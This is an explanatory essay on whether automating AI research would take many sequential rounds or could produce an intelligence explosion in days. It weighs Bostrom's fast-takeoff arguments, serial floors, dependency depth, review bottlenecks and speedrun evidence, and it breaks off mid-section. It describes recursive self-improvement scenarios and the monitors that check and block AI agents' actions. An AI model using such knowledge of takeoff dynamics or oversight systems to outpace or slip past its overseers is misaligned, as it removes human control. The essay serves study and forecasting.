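# Would automating AI research take many sequential rounds, and could it finish in days?

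## The argument that automated AI research would not finish in days

AI research and engineering is the work of building better AI systems, which includes finding ideas, writing code, running experiments, and training, testing and deploying models. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but AI companies now give a growing share of it to their own systems. This creates a feedback loop, because a system that helps build a better successor also improves the help available for building the one after that. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term recursive self-improvement for the far end of this trend, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby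 Ord applies the term to the whole range of automation, including stages at which people still do almost all the work.

Writers have long disagreed about how fast AI could improve through automated AI research. Some have held that it could go from roughly human ability to far beyond that within days. Others reply that research steps depend on earlier results, which even a million AI researchers cannot use before someone has produced them.

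### The claim that it could take days

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. Ord points out that Good assumes this step repeats, with each system creating a successor that is better at AI research than itself. Good does not estimate in this passage how long the process would take.

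*Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay by Nick Bostrom that shares its title with his later book, describes a "seed AI" that makes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Each cycle is faster than the one before, so radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. In the 2014 book, Bostrom divided possible transitions from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence into slow takeoffs, which last decades or centuries, moderate ones, which last months or years, and fast ones, which last minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not rule out a slow one. A two-year takeoff would therefore fit his forecast, and the argument about days concerns only the fast case.

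Bostrom reasoned that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power (the effort going into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). He expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because money and attention would follow, and to rise faster still after "crossover", when most of the input to further improvement comes from the system itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall. The reading-group summary includes a step-by-step reconstruction of this reasoning by a writer who rejects it, and who most doubts the assumption that crossover is close or that growth turns explosive without it. The fraction also has no term for waiting, which is a plainer gap when the question is whether research could finish in days. Ten researchers working for one year count as the same amount of effort as one researcher working for ten years,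 so the fraction implies that enough simultaneous effort can make any project as short as one likes.

Critics noticed that the result conflicts with experience. *Superintelligence 6* mentions the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that faster thought would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a transition in days or hours "simply absurd", since scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales. That is true of past projects, but people carried out all of those, and the essay concedes that the future might differ to some degree. To argue that automated research would not finish in days, critics need to identify something in the work that would stay slow even with much faster workers.

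### How developers make and improve an AI system

The systems in question are mostly built around large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers begin by pretraining the network on a vast quantity of text. The network predicts each next fragment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, so although more chips let each step take in more text, the steps still happen one after another. A training run can currently last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

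Post-training makes the resulting text predictor useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an evaluator scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator can be a test suite, a proof checker, a human rater or another model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes an evaluator in its definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning until some evaluator defines it.

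An AI system can improve very quickly when it has a good evaluator. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that played the board game Go against itself millions of times and achieved in days what would have taken a person a lifetime. It is probably the best existing example of an AI system improving itself in days. But Go has fixed rules, and the winner is clear as soon as a game ends. AlphaGo Zero also didn't get better at designing AI systems, so its gains at Go did not feed back into the research behind it.

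Developers build a harness around the model, which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and controls when it stops. An agent is a model working in a harness in a loop of observing and acting. Both developers and agents can rewrite the harness without retraining the model, so Chen and colleagues regard an agent's changes to its harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

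Deciding what to change takes experiments. Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, then estimate whether it will also work on a large one. Fortune (March 2026) described autoresearch, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's set-up in which an agent runs such trials by itself. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, left it running overnight and reported a performance gain of 19 percent after 37 experiments, or about one every thirteen minutes if it ran for eight hours. Fortune noted that this was not quite recursive self-improvement, since the agent was not refining its own training. Chan and colleagues also warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

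Last, developers test the new system for ability and safety, and then people and agents inside the company start using it for the next piece of research. A round begins when an AI system helps with an improvement and ends when that improvement is used in further work. A round that changes only the harness may take a night, while one that includes pretraining a new model can take months. Better chips require years of manufacturing and construction, so a takeoff in days would have to come from software alone. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which better software drives a large acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

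### The counter-argument in five premises

The case against days is a composite. Several authors supply parts of it, usually for purposes of their own, and none of those named below argues for the whole. Put together, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation proceeds by layers, one kind of work after another.
2. Each automated layer leaves or creates new work above it.
3. Some rounds of improvement need the results of earlier rounds.
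4. Each round has a serial floor, a shortest time it can take with current tools, however many researchers or chips one adds.
5. Running more copies of an AI researcher in parallel cannot remove that floor.

Therefore the whole process takes longer than days.

Chen and colleagues retell Anthropic's account of its own work, which fits the picture of layers. Before 2023, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots began to help, coding agents started writing code on their own, and agents now pass work to other agents. By May 2026, Claude reportedly wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's software, but choosing which problems to pursue remained a bottleneck.

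The technologist Eric Drexler argues in his essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that automation also creates work. His example is automatic differentiation. Training a network requires its gradients, which show which way to shift each weight, and researchers used to derive these by hand for every family of models. Once software such as Theano did the derivation, far more people could build neural networks, and they took on projects that nobody would have attempted before. Drexler adds that coordinating a set of tools "is itself a task", which is roughly what a higher layer of work looks like. He expects capabilities to accumulate gradually, without sudden leaps across the whole system. Yet he also writes that "automation accelerates automation", which weakens the case for a long timeline, because each layer could be automated faster than the last even if there are many of them.

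Later rounds depend on earlier ones in Ord's sequence of systems, since the third cannot exist until the second has built it. Ord's contribution is to treat the time each round takes, which he calls the generation time, as determining what kind of growth is possible. The economist Robin Hanson made a related point in a 2008 essay, reprinted in his debate volume with Yudkowsky. He wrote that tools help improve other tools, sometimes in a circle, and that the whole set can improve very quickly when the circle is short and the help is strong. He added that these favourable periods usually end soon.

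The training run is the obvious candidate for the step that sets a minimum time on sequential research. Chan and colleagues list time-intensive processes among four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion, alongside diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, and tasks that are hard to automate. They add that direct evidence on how much such processes would slow progress is lacking. Developers can repeatedly improve one model through post-training, and more efficient methods shorten the run needed to reach a given level of ability. So a three-month training run is one expensive kind of round today, and many useful rounds don't need one.

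The same paper estimates that a single leading developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, which is why one might expect copies to help. But additional researchers duplicate one another's efforts and have trouble dividing the most valuable work. The paper's supplement notes that infinite labour produces infinite progress in a finite time in the standard growth equations. The paper rejects that limit as impossible because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. It refers to the economist Phil Trammell on whether the equations hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. His 2026 paper concerns the "bounded parallelizability" of research.

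Do the premises add up to the conclusion? Let the dependency depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before, be D rounds, and let every round in that chain have the same floor s. The total time T then satisfies

T ≥ D × s.

The five premises rule out an instantaneous finish, but not a finish in days. They hold both for ten dependent rounds of three months each, which take two and a half years, and for forty dependent rounds of half an hour each, which take twenty hours. Ruling out a finish in days also requires estimates of D and s, and the conclusion depends mostly on those estimates.

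The phrase "with current tools" also matters, because better tools could reduce s. In Bostrom's 2009 description, each cycle runs faster than the one before, so he would deny that s is constant. An AI system might find a way to do in a week a training run that now takes three months, and the minimum time for the next round would then be shorter. The disagreement is over how many dependent rounds remain and how far the time for each can fall.

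### Acceleration, self-sustaining acceleration and duration

Arguments about an intelligence explosion often conflate three questions: whether AI progress speeds up as AI takes over research, whether that acceleration can sustain itself, and how long the process takes to reach a stated end point. Under a definition that Chan and colleagues take from the economist Tom Cunningham and his co-authors, acceleration sustains itself when AI systems are enough to keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The argument that automated AI research would not finish in days concerns only the third question.

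Even if automating AI research would take many sequential rounds, that settles little about whether it could finish in days. Accelerating growth can level off. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad notes that world population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, at times on an accelerating path, and that a well-known 1960 model had it reaching infinity by 2026. Current projections have it levelling off at around 11 billion. Fast growth can also take a long time to produce a large increase. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would still take twenty years. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of advances in "months or less", so one could take months, which would fit their definition but contradict the forecast of days.

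The length of a takeoff also depends on when one starts and stops timing it. In one of Bostrom's models, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. All the growth beyond a thousandfold happens in the last tenth of a month, or about three days. Timing only those days would make a process of a year and a half look like a takeoff in days.

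Here, "finish" means reaching AI that is better than the best human experts in nearly every cognitive field. This is close to Bostrom's 2009 definition of superintelligence, except that he required the machine to outperform the best human brains "vastly". The answer changes with the end point. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom Thorstad quotes, set a minimum of a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. A lower bar, such as surpassing people at AI research alone, could come much sooner, because agents can quickly test changes to AI software. The definition used here also covers biology, where, as Chan and colleagues note, progress may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

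The answer also depends on when the count starts. Counted from the first automated layers, the process has already taken longer than Bostrom could have meant by "days". The AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code took sixteen months, from January 2025 to May 2026, to rise from low single digits to over 80 percent. The forecast of days could still hold only for a later period, which begins when AI systems can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls such systems ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. The layers that people handed over before that point add no time to this later period, so any layers that slow it must emerge afterwards from the automated work itself.

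## Why automating one kind of work leaves new work to automate

For more than seventy years, people have automated one layer of software development after another, and each time the work that remained or newly appeared has formed the next layer. It is much less clear how long such layers would take if AI systems did the new work too.

### How the scarce work moves

Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to write a change to a program and a colleague needs two hours to review it. Then a coding agent starts writing such changes in a few minutes. Review used to be a fifth of the work and is now nearly all the human work that remains. There are also many more changes to review, because writing them is so much faster. The company finishes more changes than before, but its output now depends on how fast people can review them, so it will try to automate review next.

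Automating coding also creates bottlenecks in other work. A programmer who writes code by hand settles hundreds of details in the process, such as what happens when a customer leaves a field empty. When an agent writes the code, somebody has to specify those details in advance or accept the agent's guesses. Somebody also has to integrate the agent's changes, because changes that work separately can fail when combined. And when experiments take little effort to set up, researchers have more experiments worth running than chips to run them on, so choosing among them matters more.

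*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes how automating AI research might leave people spending more of their time verifying that AI systems designed and ran experiments correctly. Automated researchers would also produce more code, experiments and decisions per day, so the need for oversight would grow even if each piece of work were as good as before. The paper also notes that this need could shrink, because more capable systems might make fewer errors than people, and AI tools might do the checking better or more cheaply.

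Automating the checking creates some new work. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. To find out how good it was, the company analyzed past incidents on claude.ai and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Nobody had to do such an analysis when people did all the reviewing, and catching the remaining bugs still requires some other method.

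Larger projects also create new kinds of work. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* compares two of its author's projects. The author and two other developers built the first version of Writely, which became Google Docs, in about four months, and could keep the whole system in their heads. The author later founded Scalyr, where dozens of engineers spent ten years on a system that ran across thousands of servers. Fixing faults one at a time was hopeless, so the engineers had to find single changes that would remove a whole category of faults. They also had to choose which measurements to record, because recording everything would have produced too much data to handle. Small projects rarely need either skill. If cheap AI labour lets companies attempt much larger projects, more work of this kind will appear.

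### From machine code to fleets of agents

The first programmers of electronic computers wrote machine code, the numbers that a processor carries out as instructions. They looked up the number for each operation and tracked by hand where every instruction and value was in memory. Inserting one instruction could shift everything after it, which meant correcting addresses throughout the program. From around 1950, programmers could instead write short names such as ADD, and a program called an assembler supplied the numbers and worked out the addresses. Somebody then had to write and maintain the assembler, and programmers had longer programs and libraries of reusable routines to organise.

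IBM released the programming language Fortran in 1957. Its compiler translated algebra-like formulas into machine instructions, so programmers no longer chose the instructions themselves. They wrote much larger programs as a result, and the difficulty moved to design: dividing a program into parts, agreeing how the parts would exchange data, and finding errors in the logic. By 1968 this was serious enough for NATO to hold a conference on software engineering, where participants spoke of a software crisis. How much checking a new tool creates depends on how often the tool is wrong. Compilers added very little because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues note, compiler bugs are rare, so programmers seldom read the machine code.

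Larger programs could break in more places. Programmers used to try out a program by hand after each change, and from the late 1990s they increasingly used frameworks such as JUnit, which can rerun thousands of checks automatically. They no longer had to repeat those checks by hand, but they now had to write the tests, keep them up to date, and find out whether a failure was due to the program or the test. They also had to decide what the right result was, which a testing framework cannot do.

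*Automating software engineering*, an essay by a programmer, gives a similar example from websites. Developers used to build the same basic pages for creating and editing records by hand every time, until frameworks such as Ruby on Rails automated this work. The essay claims that in software "there is always a higher level to climb to". It was a reply to the writer Nicholas Carr, who objects that once software takes over analysis and judgement as well, people have no higher tasks left and can only enter data and monitor. Both were discussing what automation does to human skill, but if Carr is right, there is a highest level, and AI systems that reach it will have no further levels to automate.

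The first AI coding tools suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. In the spring of 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began to write and revise files without a person at each step. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the models behind them were too weak to sustain this, and the best model of the time solved 1.96 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports. Capable coding agents came into wide use in 2025. They took over much of the typing and routine repair, and one Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months. Programmers had new work to do, because they had to give agents clear instructions and suitable permissions and read changes that nobody on the team had written.

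Companies now run too many agents for people to direct each one. Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 were at work at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Letting agents pass tasks to one another removes much of the work of assigning and following up individual tasks, but it creates the new work of monitoring a very large number of agents that act within seconds. At Anthropic, an online monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out and blocks about one in 47,000. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. Hardly any of this monitoring work existed a few years earlier, and software already does nearly all of it.

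Automated test frameworks became widespread about forty years after Fortran, but capable agents came only a few years after the first AI autocomplete tools. This fits Drexler's remark that automation accelerates automation. But the dates are a weak guide to what comes next, because people did most of the work of inventing every tool in this history.

### New tasks in economics

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, examines the same pattern across whole economies. It treats production as a set of tasks that either labour or capital performs. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital (the displacement effect), while new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines bring labour back into production (the reinstatement effect). In United States data, the two effects roughly cancelled out between 1947 and 1987. Over the following thirty years,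 displacement grew stronger and reinstatement weaker.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), the economist David Autor and his co-authors compared historical lists of job titles and estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Existing jobs can change too. In an earlier article, Autor uses the example of bank tellers in the United States. Their number rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even though cash machines had taken over much of the cash handling. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but banks opened more branches, and tellers spent more of their time selling services such as loans.

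This history is a good reason to expect new tasks in AI research, but it is weak evidence that those tasks would cause delay, because it is about whether people still have work. A teller who moves from counting cash to selling loans keeps a job, but the move does not delay the bank's work. The new tasks also went to people because the machines of the time couldn't do them. Unlike a cash machine, a general AI system might take on a new task as soon as it appears. People also needed years to train for new occupations, whereas once an AI system has learned a task, a company can copy the system to as many machines as it can afford. The part of this research that applies most directly to AI workers is about complements. When one input becomes cheap and plentiful, the inputs that go with it become scarce.

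### Where the scarce work had moved by 2026

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it goes into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise came from company-wide trends, so the researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate, from this comparison, is an increase by a factor of 1.46.

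Total pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company used AI reviewers to handle most of the extra work. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The human reviews also became less detailed, with people commenting on about 21 percent of pull requests at the end, down from about 39 percent before the change.

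Review became the bottleneck at this company, and software took over much of it in less than a year. It is less clear whether the AI reviewers did the job as well as people. Engineers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, but He and colleagues note that such measures miss slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. Some delay also remained, as AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to merging. These results come from a single company that did not limit its spending on AI tools and where developers chose when to adopt them.

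Other organisations have moved in the same direction. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and that the company treats this as a case of Amdahl's law. Under this rule, the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

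Review is only one of the steps between writing code and having a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from the same calendar week a year earlier, before AI use was so widespread. Developers who combined autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180 percent more commits, which are small recorded changes to code. They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use.

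To explain the drop, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort that goes into it. The elasticity of substitution measures how far a surplus of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Their results fit a value of 0.25, which means not very far. Take a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight (an assumption for illustration), where X is the arriving code, H is human effort and both start at 1. Its output is

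Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X grows without limit while H stays at 1, output Y rises only to about 1.26, so even unlimited code adds only about 26 percent. The limit comes from keeping H fixed, since doubling both H and X doubles Y.

Anthropic has tried to measure how much AI research has been handed over to AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that, for its R&D Automation Index, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 kinds of work at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in them on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.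 Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where the AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction. No measured area had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without people.

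Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI work carries risks. The task list is also limited because it was sampled in July 2026 and cannot include kinds of work that appear later. Unless Anthropic keeps drawing new samples, the index could approach 100 percent while leaving out new layers of work.

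Anthropic's staff therefore mainly supervise a quarter of its research work. A study of more open-ended research suggests why supervision alone isn't yet enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model have shifted from what it usually receives. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, 3,000 dollars' worth of model use, and rented chips to produce a paper worth publishing.

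The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, such as a fault in the harness, or after the drafts were finished. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The original authors then graded the two papers as conference reviewers would, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

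The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with their results. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. An AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw similar failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

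The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They also disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that a runaway process is imminent.

Anthropic reports a much better result on another research problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected performance, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 percent over 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. These agents could also measure their progress by their score, while the agents in the NeurIPS test had to judge it for themselves.

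That judgement may not stay scarce for long. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases, and from the best model of April 2026 in 64 percent. This suggests that Claude is getting better at choosing what to do next. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because the researcher had chosen badly in every case.

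### When a new layer takes time

In most of this evidence, the delay comes from people, who fall behind on reviews or don't have time to release finished code. The main reply to the argument from layers is that AI systems can do the new work too, so new tasks need not delay anything. In the formula above, this means H grows along with X. Once AI systems can replace any remote research worker, the reply is nearly true by definition, because they could do any new task that a person could learn at a desk.

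The amount of review can grow without making the wait longer. Anthropic had to monitor more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, and because software did the checking, it usually took seconds per action. Similarly, if a thousand changes each need five minutes of AI review, a thousand AI reviewers working at once can finish in five minutes.

Still, an AI system may lack an ability that the new work requires. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents would not have reached a positive result even with several more weeks, because they struggled mainly with judgement and had resources to spare. Someone would first have to train a better model or build a better harness, which takes another round of improvement. The software company studied by He and colleagues did not have to wait for such a round, because usable AI reviewers already existed when its own reviewers fell behind.

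Other work has to wait for information. Senior engineers at Scalyr looked through reports of the past month's faults for patterns that would let them remove a whole category at once. An AI system could read those reports in seconds, but it would still have to wait for the month to pass unless it could reproduce the faults in a simulation. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose on most of the marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. People may need time to discover new apps, which would be a wait outside the companies that write software, or the new apps may have been worse.

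Replacing human researchers with AI would remove some delays. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI laboratories, describes a researcher who spends months refining an idea, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to give it computing power. Its author expects this politicking to be much harder to automate than coding. But AI systems doing the research might not need to automate it if they could settle most disagreements without months of persuasion. They would still have to run experiments to find out whose idea works, and wait for the results.

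The number of new layers is therefore a poor guide to how long automated research would take. A new layer adds very little time if existing AI systems can start on its work as soon as it appears and have everything they need to finish it. It slows the process only when its work has to wait for something, such as the result of an experiment or a system that nobody has built yet.

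## Which steps must wait for earlier ones, and which can be skipped

The number of layers, or kinds of work, can be very different from the dependency depth, which is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Coding, testing, review and planning are four layers, but if a single training run produced an AI system that could do all four, automating them would take one step. Designing optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, is only one layer, but it may take ten steps because a researcher has to base each design on what went wrong with the last.

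### Twelve improvements

Suppose a company wants to make twelve improvements to its AI system, and each takes a team of AI researchers one week. A single team needs twelve weeks. With more teams, the time depends on which improvements need the results of others.

If all twelve improvements are independent, the depth is 1, and twelve teams finish in a week. If each improvement needs the one before it, the depth is 12, and twelve teams take as long as one because eleven are always waiting. If four improvements are independent and the other eight form two chains of four, the depth is 4. Two teams can each work through a chain while a third makes the independent improvements, and adding a fourth team wouldn't make the work finish sooner.

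| Arrangement | Depth | One team | Three teams | Unlimited teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve independent | 1 | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Four independent, two chains of four | 4 | 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| All twelve in one chain | 12 | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |

Unlimited copies of an AI researcher can therefore shorten a project only to its depth. When steps differ in length, the limit is the chain that takes longest, which engineers call the critical path. If every step in one of the four-step chains took three weeks, the project would take twelve weeks, even though its depth was still 4. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents that search for information together, says that launching more of its agents doesn't shorten the work when one has a much longer task than the rest.

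### What makes one improvement wait for another

Some improvements need a more capable model than anyone has yet. For example, running a thousand more copies of the agents in the NeurIPS test would probably not have helped, because each copy would have had the same weak judgement.

Other improvements work only in combination with an earlier change. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Adam, an optimizer that saves computing power in training transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Most of the best LSTMs, an older kind of network, used other optimizers, so somebody who tested Adam only on LSTMs could easily have underrated it.

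An improvement can also solve a problem that an earlier change created. For example, nobody had to monitor 30,000 agents at once until companies ran that many.

More researchers can get around some of these dependencies. If change B might work only together with change A, they can test A, B and the pair at the same time, without waiting to see whether A is useful alone. But the number of combinations doubles with each added change. Twelve optional changes give 4,096 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model with ten trillion weights of one bit each. Storing every possible setting of those weights would require a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have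 to use early results to decide what to try next, which means later experiments must wait for earlier ones.

The order of past discoveries can also make a chain of steps look longer than it had to be. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, a mechanism that lets a network pass information between distant parts of a text. If Douglas is right, the transformer came two years late because nobody had combined known ideas, and an AI system with broad knowledge might have done so sooner. But this is easier to argue in hindsight, and Douglas has not finished the essay meant to make the case.

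### The NanoGPT speedrun

In a paper on the bounded parallelizability of research, Trammell suggests studying the history of the NanoGPT speedrun to find which improvements people could have discovered at the same time, and which reinforce each other so strongly that people probably had to find them in sequence. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The code behind every record is public.

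Nobody appears to have published a study of which improvements had to wait for earlier ones. A direct test would add each improvement by itself to the original code. If an improvement helped about as much there as it did when it set its record, it did not have to wait for the others.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 training-time records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. The count is only an upper limit on how many steps had to happen in sequence, because people may have found improvements one after another that they could have found in parallel.

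*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists what changed in the first ten records, which brought the time down to 7.8 minutes. Record 3 introduced a new optimizer called Muon, record 4 improved it, and record 6 spread Muon's extra computation across the chips. Records 4 and 6 both depended on record 3, but nothing in the list indicates that record 6 depended on record 4, so this chain has two or three steps. The other changes look unrelated to Muon. They include a newer version of PyTorch and a switch to less precise numbers, which somebody could probably have tried at the start.

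But short descriptions can hide dependencies. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account of some later improvements, lists the seconds saved by individual changes, which makes the changes look independent. One of them, a faster way to multiply matrices when the result is symmetric, saved one second. Muon computes many such products, so this change would have been much less useful before record 3, which introduced Muon.

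METR also classified the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas a 3.0-fold speedup, and ideas invented in the contest a 1.6-fold speedup. These factors multiply, so imported ideas account for slightly more than half of the total on a logarithmic scale. Nobody needed the earlier records to discover the imported ideas, although people outside the contest had to develop some of them first. Record 12, for example, gained 30 percent by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released programming tool. Muon was the only invention among the first twenty records, but about a third of the later records were inventions. The contestants may have been running out of ready-made ideas, in which case later progress would depend more on what they had already learned.

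The contest has a second track with a model almost three times as large. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach's own analysis of the speedrun, most of the progress on that track came from adopting the smaller model's improvements in essentially one iteration. So people can adopt many improvements at once after somebody has found them. An AI system that already knows the improvements can skip steps in the same way, but at the frontier of research it has to find them first.

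As METR warns, lists of records also leave out failures. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes testing changes in a couple of dozen versions of the code, and most of the changes made the result worse. One technique, Exclusive Self-Attention, narrowly missed the accuracy target every time in its textbook form. It worked after its strength was made adjustable and it was applied only in layers without paired attention, which came from an earlier record. So an idea can be available from the start and still need work to fit the system that exists when somebody tries it.

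Experiments with AI agents also suggest that some steps depend on earlier ones. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compares independent attempts at a problem with attempts that build on earlier ones. Some sequential method generally did better, which suggests that earlier results were useful to later attempts, although the best method varied with the task and the model, and the sequential attempts were less diverse. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks. They raised the average best score on a programming-contest problem by 21 percent, but brought no gain on the task closest to AI research, which was based on Karpathy's autoresearch. This is weak evidence of dependency, because it is only one task and the parallel agents may have had other difficulties, as they also slowed down when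 their sessions grew longer.

### How improvements combine and depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements that matter more than most of those in the speedrun. They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the old one's accuracy with half the computing power has a gain of 2.

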